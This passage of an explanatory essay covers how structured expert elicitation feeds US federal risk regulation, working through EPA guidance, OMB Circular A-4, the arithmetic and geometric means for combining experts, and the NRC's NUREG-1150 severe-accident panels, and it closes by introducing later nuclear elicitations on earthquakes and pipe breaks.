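# Structured expert elicitation as evidence in US federal risk regulation

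## What structured expert elicitation is and how it enters a federal rule

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining experts' judgments about a defined uncertain quantity as probabilities. Analysts give each expert the same question and evidence, interview them under a written protocol, and record their reasons along with their numbers. Regulators use the method when they must decide before data are available, or when the data cannot be collected, such as how often a reactor's containment building holds after the core melts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used elicitation in NUREG-1150, its study of severe reactor accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it to assess deaths from fine particles in the air, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it in the analysis behind a proposal to limit nicotine in cigarettes.

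The method grew out of the decision theory of the early 1950s. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, the person can be described as assigning a definite probability to each uncertain event and choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Probability in this sense is a degree of belief, so an expert can assign one to an event that has never happened and therefore has no observed frequency. Recent surveys and forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of AI catastrophe, meaning an event that AI causes or enables and that kills a very large number of people, possibly everyone. Whether such a probability could support a federal rule depends partly on how elicitation works and where its results enter the rulemaking process.

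### What counts as an elicitation

The fullest federal account of the method is EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011). A task force of agency staff wrote it after several years of internal discussion, and a panel of EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed a draft. It has no force as guidance or policy, as its authors state on the first page. They define expert elicitation as "a formal systematic process to obtain quantitative judgments on scientific questions", and the committee behind the National Academies' *Approaches to Accounting for Uncertainty* took over that definition. Five elements must all be present before the task force will call an exercise an elicitation:

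- a problem definition that passes the clairvoyance test, explained below;
- a formal protocol, which keeps the interviews consistent and guards against known errors of judgment;
- a body of relevant evidence that the analysts identify, summarize and share with every expert;
- formal encoding, in which the expert turns a judgment into probabilities, typically with the help of a neutral interviewer;
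- a quantitative output, usually a probability or a probability distribution.

These are minimum conditions. An exercise can have all five and still be poor.

A question passes the clairvoyance test if an all-knowing being could answer it without requesting any clarification. The task force gives the example of a homeowner who worries that her children are taking in lead from the yard and asks a clairvoyant for the average concentration of lead in the surface soil at her home. The clairvoyant cannot answer until she specifies whether "at my home" means within the legal property boundaries and how deep "surface" goes. She settles on the top two inches and excludes the paved areas, since the children will not dig beneath them. She also has to specify the day, because the concentration, in milligrams of lead per kilogram of soil, changes with the moisture in the ground. Her final question, which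 has exactly one answer, is about the average concentration of lead today, in mg/kg at today's moisture, in the top two inches of unpaved soil inside the property line.

The answer to each of the clairvoyant's questions could change the number, even though none of the questions is about the science of lead. Two experts who pictured different soil depths would report different concentrations and appear to disagree about contamination, when they had only understood the question differently. This happens in real controversies. Allan Mazur, who studied the disputes over nuclear power and water fluoridation in the 1970s, found that in many of the conflicts among experts, the two sides were arguing about different points.

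Requiring experts to give numbers removes another source of false agreement and disagreement. When EPA was considering a more verbal description of cancer hazards, Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy analyst at Carnegie Mellon University, asked members of the Science Advisory Board's executive committee what probabilities they attached to "likely" and "not likely". The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied among members by four orders of magnitude, and the highest they would call "not likely" varied by more than five. The two ranges overlapped.

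Much of what agencies call expert judgment lacks these features. Analysts use judgment to choose a sampling strategy or a rule for discarding outliers, but usually nobody records that judgment as a probability. Peer reviewers and advisory committees such as the Science Advisory Board bring knowledge and experience to a draft, but EPA's task force notes that they generally do not work under a formal protocol designed to counter bias. Advisory committees also advise agencies on what to do, whereas the task force limited elicitation to the state of knowledge, such as how many deaths a pollutant causes. It left values and preferences, such as how many deaths are tolerable, to appointed or elected officials.

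Elicitation also differs from an opinion survey in how participants are chosen. A survey draws a random sample so that the share of respondents who hold a view estimates the share in the population. An elicitation panel is deliberately selected to span the range of credible scientific views, however common each one is. The share of panel members who hold a view is therefore weak evidence of how many scientists hold it or whether it is correct. The task force quotes David Keith, a climate policy researcher, as saying that the fraction of experts holding a view "is not proportional to the probability of that view being correct".

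An elicitation describes what the experts know and how unsure they are at the time of the interview. It produces no new experimental data or measurements, and a good study published the following year should change its results. The National Academy of Sciences advised EPA in 2002 to label clearly which estimates come from data and which from expert opinion, and the task force repeated the advice.

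### The steps

Once the question is clear, the analysts decide how finely to divide it. Suppose an agency wants the probability that a chemical at a given concentration in air raises mortality by 10 percent. It can ask each expert the whole question, or it can ask dosimetry specialists what internal dose the concentration produces and health scientists how that dose affects mortality. Dividing the question lets experts answer within their own fields, but the analysts must then work out how the parts depend on one another, and the evidence that this improves the answers is mixed. Experts also make better judgments about quantities they have observed. Atmospheric scientists have watched tracer plumes spread downwind, so they can judge a plume's width at ten kilometers. Few of them have any intuition for the two parameters in the power-law formula that modelers fit to such plumes. If analysts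 ask about widths instead, they must find parameter values that reproduce the experts' answers, a hard mathematical problem that may have no solution or several.

Analysts commonly find experts by counting publications, asking published scientists to nominate colleagues, or asking professional societies for names. In its 1996 guidance for nuclear-waste work, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for people who have relevant knowledge and proven ability to apply it, who together represent diverse independent approaches, and who will disclose conflicts of interest and be publicly identified with their judgments. Practitioners have not settled whether the sponsoring agency should pick the panel. Doing so gives the agency control over quality, but having a contractor choose looks more independent and may also keep the panel outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which imposes requirements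 on groups that give the government collective advice.

Most panels are small. The task force cites an informal survey of 38 studies, in which almost 90 percent used 11 or fewer experts and the largest used 24. One reason is that experts who trained on the same literature tend to make the same errors, so each additional expert adds less new information. Another is that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) treats elicitations as subject to the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which an agency generally needs OMB's approval before questioning more than nine outsiders. The task force observed that this burden might by itself be reason enough to keep a panel small.

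**Briefing.** Each expert receives a binder of journal articles and other evidence that represents every technically legitimate position. Experts may add material, including unpublished data. Many projects hold a workshop beforehand, where the experts discuss the evidence and criticize the draft questions. Analysts also test the protocol on at least one scientist who will not sit on the panel.

**Training.** The most consistent finding in research on elicitation is that people are overconfident. Morgan and Max Henrion, in a 1990 textbook on uncertainty, collected 21 studies in which respondents gave 98 percent intervals for quantities with known answers. The truth fell outside those intervals between 5 and 55 percent of the time, when it should have done so 2 percent of the time. Telling people about overconfidence and urging them to widen their ranges helped modestly. Detailed feedback on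 their own errors helped a good deal with yes-or-no questions, but only marginally with continuous quantities, which regulators most often need.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. In one experiment, before asking people to estimate annual deaths from various causes, researchers told some of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and others that electrocution killed 1,000. The two groups' estimates for all the other causes shifted toward the number they had heard. An expert's own first answer can have the same effect, so an interviewer who begins with the median risks getting other percentiles that are too close to it. Many interviewers ask for the extremes first.

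**Eliciting percentiles.** The interview usually takes place in the expert's office, with an analyst and a subject specialist asking the questions. In the example of lead in the yard, again with invented numbers, the interviewer asks for a concentration so low that the expert sees only a 1-in-20 chance that the truth lies below it. The expert says 40 mg/kg, which is the 5th percentile. The expert then gives 600 mg/kg as the 95th percentile, which the truth has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding, and 150 mg/kg as the median, which the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. Together these values describe one expert's subjective probability distribution. The interviewer can then test the upper limit by asking whether the expert could explain a laboratory result of 900 mg/kg. An expert who readily thinks of three explanations has probably set the limit too low. Some analysts reverse the procedure,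 fixing a value such as 400 mg/kg and asking for the probability that the truth exceeds it. Others use a probability wheel, a disc with a colored wedge that the expert enlarges or shrinks until a spin seems as likely to land on it as the event is to occur. The wheel works for moderate probabilities but not for very small ones, because a wedge of one part in a million is too thin to see.

Percentages can also mislead because some people say "fifty percent" when they mean that they have no idea, and analysts who take the figure literally then treat ignorance as even odds. The economist G. L. S. Shackle objected in the 1970s that probabilities that sum to one presuppose a complete list of possible outcomes, which experts often do not have. This objection carries little weight for lead in soil, where the answer must be some concentration, but it is much harder to dismiss for a new kind of accident.

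**Feedback.** The analysts send each expert the recorded answers and reasoning to confirm or correct. Often they also convene the panel so that members can compare their distributions and argue over the differences. In EPA's elicitation on chronic lung injury from ozone, the experts gave a second round of judgments after such a meeting. A group can pool its members' information, but it can also defer to its most forceful member and end up with too narrow a range, which is why EPA's early projects mostly interviewed experts separately.

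The final record of an elicitation contains the protocol, the evidence, the experts' names and affiliations, and the reasoning behind each judgment. There is disagreement over whether readers should also learn which expert gave which number. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has shaped much of the field, holds that scientific accountability requires it. Others reply that experts will not speak candidly if they must later defend a number that their employer dislikes. Agencies send the completed study to outside reviewers, and OMB's 2004 Peer Review Bulletin sets the minimum requirements for that review. The reviewers assess how the elicitation was conducted, not the experts' judgments.

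### Combining several experts

An analyst who has distributions from eight experts must decide whether to merge them, and should first look at why they differ. If the experts' ranges overlap and only the centers vary, averaging cancels some of the noise. If an epidemiologist and a toxicologist trust different kinds of evidence and their ranges hardly overlap, the average may describe a result that neither believes. EPA's task force advised against merging in the second case, and recommended showing the individual results even when an analyst does merge them. Analysts may still have reason to merge, because a cost-benefit model usually needs a single input and officials usually want a single answer.

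The most common way to combine experts' judgments is equal weighting, which averages their distributions. Some analysts instead use performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who score better on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will learn. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler reviewed the evidence in 1999 and concluded that simple averages tend to perform quite well and are easier to defend in public, because the agency doesn't have to explain why one scientist counts for more than another.

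"Average" is ambiguous, though, and for rare events the ambiguity matters enormously. Say that one expert puts the yearly probability of some disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million. The arithmetic mean adds the two and divides by two:

(0.001 + 0.0000001) / 2 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000.

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

√(0.001 × 0.0000001) = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

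The two means differ by a factor of 50. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest risk estimate, while the geometric mean treats a tenfold difference the same way at any scale, so the lowest estimate affects it as much as the highest.

| Invented panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same two, plus another expert at 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 3,000 | about 1 in 464,000 |
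| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 3.2 million |

If the calm expert's estimate changes from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of more than 30. An expert who answered zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers. The case for the arithmetic mean is that it follows from the rules of probability if the analyst thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right number. The case for the geometric mean is that one alarmist or one careless answer should not determine the result. If the disaster would kill a million people, the calm expert's original estimate leads to 500 expected deaths a year under the arithmetic mean and 10 under the geometric mean. At $10 million per death avoided, a rule that removed the danger would be worth $5 billion a year using the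 arithmetic mean and $100 million using the geometric mean.

### From the number to the rule

Those dollar figures belong in a regulatory impact analysis (RIA), the study of costs and benefits that an agency prepares for a major rule and that OMB reviews. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires this analysis as far as the statute behind the rule allows. In an RIA, the agency forecasts what will happen with the rule and without it, and both forecasts contain guesses. In *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a paper for the Department of Health and Human Services, Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill (2021) write that when benefits seem to exceed costs, the analyst's task is to judge how likely it is that the uncertainties would reverse that conclusion.

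OMB's September 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, describes three levels of treatment for uncertainty. An agency can discuss the uncertainties in words, change the main assumptions one at a time and report how the result moves, or carry out a formal probabilistic analysis. OMB requires the formal analysis for rules with economic effects of $1 billion a year or more. It acknowledges that agencies will often lack the data for one, and calls "expert solicitation" "a useful way to fill key gaps in your ability to assess uncertainty". The usual word is elicitation, and EPA's task force assumed that OMB meant the same thing.

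OMB also says analysts should combine the experts' distributions with other data in a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that draws a random value from the distribution for each uncertain input, calculates costs and benefits, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose a rule costs $600 million a year and the agency values an avoided death at $10 million, so the rule breaks even at 60 avoided deaths a year. The experts' combined distribution for deaths avoided has a 5th percentile of 20, a median of 100 and a 95th percentile of 400. At the median, the benefits are $1 billion and the rule looks worthwhile. But 60 falls between the 5th percentile and the median, so the chance that the rule avoids fewer than 60 deaths is between 5 and 50 percent. The simulation replaces that range with a single estimate and also accounts for uncertainty about costs. If the agency used only the median, the official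 deciding on the rule would not know that there was a substantial chance of a net loss.

The circular gives elicitation a fairly modest role. OMB envisions experts quantifying particular parameters and relationships in a model that also draws on data. Where uncertainty is large enough to change the decision, it suggests that agencies consider doing more research before they regulate, weighing the cost of delay. The circular does not discuss cases where the elicited number is nearly all the evidence.

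OMB replaced Circular A-4 on November 9, 2023, with a longer version. *Redline of 2023 OMB Draft Circular A 4* (2023), published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, shows a full section on uncertainty in the draft of that version. In early 2025, the White House ordered OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 text, which includes the "expert solicitation" passage and applies in late 2026.

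Commenting on OMB's plans in 2003, the American Bar Association argued that where the science is too uncertain to support a probability distribution, one produced by guesswork risks a "false sense of precision", and that agencies should use such methods sparingly and disclose every use. The National Academy of Sciences had been more permissive in 1994. It conceded that subjective probabilities are hard to use in regulation and that people will suspect bias, but pointed out that bias, real or perceived, already pervaded the single-number estimates that EPA was using. An elicited distribution at least exposes the judgment to criticism. Both positions are compatible with *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014), which holds that elicited distributions can be a valuable addition to other evidence, but that on some topics no experts have the knowledge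 to make informed predictions. It is hard to tell in advance which topics those are. The NRC's most recent guidance, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), recommends expert judgment where data are sparse or inapplicable, or where an issue is very uncertain or too complex to model accurately. The Bar Association's concern is also strongest under those conditions.

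An elicited number can appear in an RIA without being the reason for a rule. EPA's task force reported in 2011 that the agency's elicitations had mainly improved its estimates of risks and benefits and had not directly supported a regulatory decision. Elicited numbers can still matter a great deal when a rule is reviewed by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB to which agencies must submit significant draft rules before publication. Until 2025 the independent regulatory commissions were exempt, including the NRC, the agency with the longest experience of elicitation. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires them to submit their draft regulatory actions before publication too.

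## NUREG-1150: expert panels on severe reactor accidents, 1987 to 1990

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's best-known use of elicitation is NUREG-1150, which estimated how often severe accidents would happen at five American nuclear power plants and how much harm they would do. In a severe accident, the reactor core loses its cooling water, overheats and starts to melt. Three of the plants, Surry in Virginia, Zion in Illinois and Sequoyah in Tennessee, have Westinghouse reactors, which keep the water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Grand Gulf in Mississippi have General Electric reactors, which let it boil. The agency issued a first draft in February 1987, a heavily revised second draft in June 1989 and the final version, *Severe Accident Risks*, in December 1990.

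Utilities' records of pumps that failed to start and valves that stuck helped the analysts estimate how often a plant might lose its cooling. They had almost no such data on what happens after the core begins to melt. Three Mile Island, in 1979, was the only large core melt at a US commercial plant, and there the steel vessel around the core held. The analysts still had to estimate how quickly a core would melt through its vessel, how much hydrogen the hot metal would produce, and whether the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, would survive. Researchers had small experiments and several computer codes that simulated parts of an accident, but the codes disagreed.

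The NRC had attempted such an estimate once before, in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). The study examined Surry and Peach Bottom and concluded that core melts were more likely than people had believed but would do much less harm. In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis objected that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC therefore made numerical uncertainty ranges one of the aims of NUREG-1150.

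### The first draft and its critics

The 1987 draft already used expert judgment where data were lacking. Readers sent the NRC 55 sets of comments, totaling about 800 pages. Three committees also reviewed the draft, two for the NRC and one for the American Nuclear Society. One of the NRC's committees, under the physicist Herbert Kouts, looked only at how the draft estimated uncertainty. Critics complained that many of the experts came from the laboratories doing the study, and that the draft gave ranges of risk without showing which values within them were more likely.

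A 1988 conference paper from the project, *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, presents the new elicitation process as a response to both the Lewis and the Kouts committees. Sandia National Laboratories' *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events* (1989), which records one part of the new elicitations, claims improvements in nearly every step: choosing and training experts, selecting and presenting questions, conducting interviews and combining the answers. It also describes the new process as time-consuming and expensive.

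### The redesigned procedure

Sandia ran most of the new elicitations. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) describes ten steps, from choosing the questions to writing up the answers.

The risk model had a very large number of uncertain inputs, and the project could take only a few to outside experts. An input qualified if it was very uncertain and could change the estimated risk, if reactor specialists disagreed about it, or if the first draft had handled it badly. The experts could add or drop questions, although the budget discouraged additions. The final list had 28 questions: six on how often cores would be damaged, fourteen on how the accident would develop and whether the containment would hold, and eight on how much radioactive material would escape. The project's staff and other laboratory specialists supplied distributions for many less important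 inputs. For the frequency of core damage, the staff acted as a panel.

Seven panels of three to ten people answered the 28 questions. The project asked national laboratories, utilities, reactor makers, engineering firms and state officials for nominations. It wanted people with publications or hands-on experience and different points of view. It also meant to exclude anyone with a stake in the findings, but in practice it could not do both. The panel on events inside the reactor vessel included a Westinghouse engineer, a manager from the utilities' research institute and an NRC employee. Joseph Murphy, one of the three NRC officials who managed the whole project, sat on the panel for accident frequencies. Harper and colleagues concede that they could not satisfy every criterion for every expert. Excluding everyone with a stake would have removed many of the people who had worked on core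 melts.

Each panel began with half a day of training from a specialist in probability judgment. Stephen Hora of the University of Hawaii trained the in-vessel panel, covering overconfidence, anchoring, the tendency to overestimate rare events, and the influence of dominant personalities. The experts then took a 16-question test designed to demonstrate overconfidence, and most of them gave ranges that were too narrow. The project did not use the scores to adjust or weight the experts' later answers.

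At the next meeting the analysts presented the questions, the evidence and a suggested decomposition of each question into simpler ones. They usually left out their own probabilities so that the experts would not anchor on them. The experts could replace the suggested decomposition with their own, and some did. They then had one to four months to read, run calculations and prepare an analysis.

When the panel met again, the members explained their methods and evidence to one another but did not discuss their final numbers, because the project feared that they would move their estimates toward the group's. Each expert then gave those numbers in a private interview of about two hours with two interviewers, one who knew probability and one who knew reactor risk. The experts later checked the written account of their reasoning, and in a few cases where someone did not reply, the project assumed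 approval. The reports name the experts on each question but label their individual numbers Expert A, Expert B and so on.

The analysts gave each expert's answers equal weight when combining them. Harper and colleagues wanted to preserve the full disagreement among the experts, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also cited studies in which simple averages had performed best. If an expert had not answered for a particular accident condition and had no similar case to borrow from, the analysts filled the gap with the average of the other experts' answers. They knew that this narrowed the range of answers, which could hide some uncertainty, and tried to do it rarely.

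Harper and colleagues wanted to describe without bias how uncertain the specialists were. They did not claim that the result was a best estimate of risk or that it reduced uncertainty, and they warned that the true risk could lie outside the ranges.

### One question: does the hot leg break first?

The first of the 28 questions put to the in-vessel panel concerned a Westinghouse plant that has lost all electric power and whose steam generators have boiled dry. The experts were asked for the probability that either of two pipes, the hot leg or the surge line, would burst before the reactor vessel failed. The hot leg is a thick pipe that carries water from the vessel to a steam generator, and the surge line is a smaller pipe that connects the hot leg to the tank that controls the pressure. In this accident, the water around the core boils away at about 2,500 pounds per square inch, and very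 hot gas flows through both pipes while the core melts toward the bottom of the vessel. Steel that is hot enough and under enough stress slowly stretches until it bursts, a process called creep rupture.

It is better for a pipe to burst before the reactor vessel fails, because the break releases the pressure into the containment. The molten core then pours out when the vessel fails. If the pipes hold, the pressure can blast the melt out as fine droplets that heat the air in the containment very quickly, perhaps enough to break the building open. Engineers call this direct containment heating. An early pipe break also reduces the stress on the thin tubes in the steam generators. If those tubes burst, radioactive gas can escape outside without passing through the containment.

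The three experts were William Camp of Sandia, Vernon Denny of the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, and Robert Lutz of Westinghouse. They considered three cases. In Case 1, nothing leaks and the pressure stays high. In Case 2, the steam generators are dry but the seals on the coolant pumps leak, which lowers the pressure for a time. In Case 3, the seals leak and the steam generators still have water. The experts thought a pipe break was so unlikely in Case 3 that they gave no distributions for that case.

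**Expert A** split Case 1 into two questions: how hot the hottest part of the piping would get, and how likely steel at that temperature was to fail. He relied most on simulations that he had run himself. Some of his answers were:

| Temperature of the hottest section, for at least six minutes | Probability that it gets no hotter than this | Probability of failure at this temperature |
|---|---|---|
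| 900 K (about 630°C) | 10% | 0 |
| 1,000 K (about 730°C) | 20% | 50% |
| 1,200 K (about 930°C) | 50% | 100% |

So he saw a 50 percent chance that the metal would pass 1,200 K and certainly fail, and a 10 percent chance that it would stay below 900 K and certainly hold. In the remaining 40 percent of cases, it might or might not fail. Combining the probabilities in his full table gives an overall failure probability of about 77 percent. He had earlier estimated 67 to 75 percent without breaking the question up.

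Expert B estimated whether a pipe would fail before the vessel did. He considered the time from the uncovering of the core to vessel failure, how much of that time the pipe would spend at bursting temperature, and how long it could survive there. He first set the bursting temperature at 1,200 K. In discussion, Expert A argued that six minutes at 1,000 K would be enough to burst the pipe, so Expert B lowered his figure to 1,100 K and added four minutes to his heating times. His median time to vessel failure was 120 minutes. If the vessel failed before about 100 minutes, the pipes would hardly have time to heat up. If it lasted 120 minutes, the surge line would spend about 20 minutes at bursting temperature, and he expected it to survive only about six. He put the chance that a pipe would fail first at 65 percent. This was very close to the chance he gave the vessel of lasting more than 100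 minutes, so nearly all of his answer depended on that judgment.

Expert C relied mainly on MAAP, a computer code that the nuclear industry had developed. He split the question into cases by how much of the zirconium around the fuel had reacted with steam, a reaction that releases heat and hydrogen, and by whether the vessel bottom would last more than ten minutes after the core fell onto it. He gave a 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile for each case. The probabilities of the cases came from the panel's answers to two other questions, so his distribution was partly correlated with the one for hydrogen. To preserve this correlation, the analysts combined the three experts' distributions by simulation, with each expert equally represented.

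The experts gave distributions for the probability of a pipe break. Expert B thought the physics either guaranteed a break or ruled it out, but he did not know which. The other two also allowed for conditions in which the pipe might or might not break. The averages below come from integrating the distributions that Harper and colleagues published.

| Case 1 | Chance that a pipe never breaks first | Chance that it always does | Average probability |
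|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 50% | 0.77 |
| Expert B | 35% | 65% | 0.65 |
| Expert C | under 1% | 20% | 0.87 |
| Combined | 14% | 44% | 0.76 |

Harper and colleagues summarize the combined result as a probability of approximately 99 percent that the pipes fail. This is the median of the combined distribution, and the average is 76 percent. The chance of the dangerous outcome, in which the pipes hold, is therefore 1 percent by the median and 24 percent by the average. The NRC's model used the whole distribution, so the summary did not distort the risk estimates. An analyst who copied only the 99 percent into another study would have understated the chance that the pipes hold by a factor of about 24.

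In Case 2 the experts nearly agreed that a pipe break was impossible or very unlikely. Expert A gave a 50 percent chance that it could not happen and a low probability if it could, Expert B gave 0.3 percent, and Expert C gave zero. Expert A based his distribution on a single simulation and said he would feel more secure with others. That simulation was Expert B's only source for this case, and he said he would have given a higher probability without it. Expert C had a separate argument, that low-pressure steam carries too little heat. Two of the three estimates therefore depended on the same run of one code, though readers who saw only the similar numbers might take all three as independent.

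### From the panels to a range of risk

The analysts fed the combined distributions into the risk model by Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo simulation that divides each distribution into bands of equal probability and draws one value from each, so that a modest number of runs covers the whole range. In 100 runs, the probability of a Case 1 pipe break would be 0 in about 14, 1 in about 44, and somewhere in between in the rest. The model then calculates in turn how often the core is damaged, whether the containment fails, how much radioactive material escapes, and how many people it harms. The reported range is the spread of the results across the runs.

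NUREG-1150 did not estimate uncertainty in its last stage, the effects outside the plant, apart from variation in the weather, because the schedule left no time. The base calculation assumed, for example, that 99.5 percent of people within ten miles would evacuate. The published ranges are therefore too narrow in at least this respect. The NRC later joined European researchers in a separate elicitation on accident consequences.

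The figures below are the NRC's final estimates for accidents that begin with equipment failure or operator error, per million reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

| Plant | Core damage, 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Early deaths, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 | 2 |
| Peach Bottom | 0.35 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 13 | 0.03 |
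| Sequoyah | 12 | 37 | 57 | 180 | 26 |
| Grand Gulf | 0.17 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 12 | 0.008 |
| Zion | 110 | 240 | 340 | 840 | 110 |

At Surry, the 95th percentile for core damage frequency is about 19 times the 5th. The range for early deaths, those within a year of the accident, is much wider, from below one in a billion per reactor-year to about five in a million, a factor of several thousand. Most of the extra width comes from the stages after core damage, where the panels and the project staff supplied the inputs that mattered most. Comparing the two ranges gives only a rough measure of how much the elicited inputs contributed, because the core damage figures also contain some judgment. Most of Surry's risk of early death comes from rare accidents that bypass the containment, such as a failure of the valves that separate the high-pressure reactor system from low-pressure pipes outside the building.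 One of the 28 elicited questions was the probability of that valve failure.

The mean for early deaths at Surry is roughly 30 times the median because a few runs, in which several unfavorable values coincided, account for most of the mean. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned readers about this and added that an estimated mean could shift by about a factor of two through chance in the sampling.

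The NRC compared the results with its safety goals, one of which is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of dying in an accident. All five plants were well within this limit in this analysis. The comparison left out earthquakes, for which the agency published estimates of core damage but not of deaths. The agency had two sets of expert-based earthquake estimates that differed considerably, and no accepted way to compare deaths from the reactor with deaths from the earthquake itself.

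### What the reviewers concluded

Because the first draft had met so much criticism, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the second one through a formal peer review. In June 1989 it set up a special committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, with members from American universities and laboratories and from German and Swedish nuclear safety organizations. The chair, Kouts, had led one of the reviews of the first draft. The committee reported in August 1990. The American Nuclear Society's committee had finished its own review in June, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of outside experts, sent comments in November.

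All three groups were broadly favorable and advised the NRC to publish soon, without extensive new analysis, but they also gave warnings. The Kouts committee cautioned against reading much into very low numbers. In response, the NRC added a note to its charts advising caution about estimated risks at or below one in ten million per reactor-year, because events outside the analysis could matter more. The mean early-death figures for Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf are both below that level.

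The American Nuclear Society's committee thought the second draft differed so much from the first that the first was obsolete. The NRC agreed and recommended that nobody use the first draft any longer. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said that only people who thoroughly understood the limits of the results should use them. The NRC agreed but could not enforce this. It made modest changes for the final version and did almost no new calculations.

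### What the NRC used it for

The NRC described the study as a resource for its staff and "not the sole basis for making plant-specific or generic regulatory decisions". Those decisions also had to consider other evidence, including existing requirements and cost-benefit studies. The agency also said the five plants could not represent the others, since small differences in design and operation can change the risk a great deal.

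The study's most direct use was in the NRC's program of individual plant examinations. In November 1988 the agency asked the operators of every licensed plant to look for its weak points in severe accidents, and nearly all of them chose to do a probabilistic risk analysis. NUREG-1150 gave the staff examples of what such an analysis might find. The staff also planned to use it to rank safety issues, direct research and inspections, and study what operators could do once an accident had started. At Zion, the estimated frequency of core damage was high largely because one cooling-water system supported several safety systems. Experts also estimated the frequency of pipe breaks in that system. The owner agreed to make changes, and the NRC calculated that they would cut the estimated frequency of core damage to roughly a fifth.

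The NRC later used the study in cost-benefit analysis as well. Its 1997 handbook for regulatory analyses used radiation doses from the five plants to estimate the value of preventing an accident. When the agency relaxed its rule on hydrogen control in 2003 and dropped the requirement for certain equipment, it drew on risk studies that included NUREG-1150. In these cases the elicited distributions affected regulation only indirectly, through risk estimates that the agency used along with engineering evidence and legal requirements.

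### How the judgments have held up

Operating experience is a weak test of the core damage frequencies. American plants have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. If every reactor had Zion's mean frequency, the highest in the table, the expected number of core melts over that time would be about 1.5, and the chance of having none would be above 20 percent. The record is therefore compatible with every mean in the table. The panels' judgments about the physics of an accident are easier to check, because researchers could run experiments on some of the same questions.

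In the 1990s, researchers at Sandia and Argonne National Laboratory tested direct containment heating by using steam to blast hot molten material into scale models of the Zion and Surry containments. The walls and equipment near the vessel caught much of the melt, and the hydrogen burned too slowly to add its full effect to the peak pressure. Studies for the NRC concluded that this process was very unlikely to break the containment at Zion, and extended that conclusion to most similar Westinghouse plants. The panels had already judged early containment failure unlikely at Surry, at about 1 percent of core damage accidents. The experiments supported that judgment and suggested that the panels' estimate was somewhat too high.

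At Peach Bottom, a panel of six experts assessed whether molten core spreading over the floor would burn through the containment's steel liner. Some were nearly certain that the liner would fail, and others were nearly certain that it would not. Weighting them equally produced a probability in the middle, which few of them held. Work for the NRC in the early 1990s found that the answer depended mainly on water. The liner would very probably survive if the pool on the floor was deep enough, and would almost certainly fail if the floor was dry. The middle value therefore reflected the panel's disagreement fairly but was a poor prediction for either condition. Identifying the deciding variable helped operators more than a better averaging method could have, because it showed that getting water onto the floor was worth the effort.

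In 2012 the NRC published its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) for Peach Bottom and Surry. In the simulations of a long loss of power at Surry, the hot leg burst hours before the vessel failed, which agrees with the majority view of the panel in Case 1. If the simulations are right, Expert C, with an average probability of 0.87, came closest. But no one has ever observed a hot leg burst in a core melt, and SOARCA is another computer simulation, descended from the same research program that gave the experts their evidence.

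SOARCA also found that accidents would develop more slowly and release less radioactive material than earlier studies had assumed, with essentially no early deaths. That suggests the NUREG-1150 estimates of early death were too high. The comparison is imperfect because SOARCA analyzed a few important accident sequences in detail and did not total the risk from all of them. Much of the difference also comes from two decades of improvements to models of how radioactive material moves and settles, which the experts did not have in 1988.

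The Fukushima accident of 2011 was relevant to another question on the list. The containment loads panel had considered whether hydrogen could burn inside the reactor building at Peach Bottom and wreck it. At Fukushima, three reactors with the same type of containment as Peach Bottom melted down, and hydrogen explosions destroyed the upper parts of three reactor buildings. One accident cannot show whether the panel's probability was right, but it does show that the question was worth asking.

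## Later nuclear elicitations: earthquake hazard and pipe breaks

In NUREG-1150, the NRC could not reconcile two sets of earthquake estimates for reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains, both published in 1989. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced one for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, produced the other. The argument over them led to the guidance on expert judgment that the NRC still applies to earthquakes. In the 2000s the agency elicited expert estimates of how often reactor pipes break and found that the result depended heavily on how it averaged them.

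### Two estimates for the same reactors

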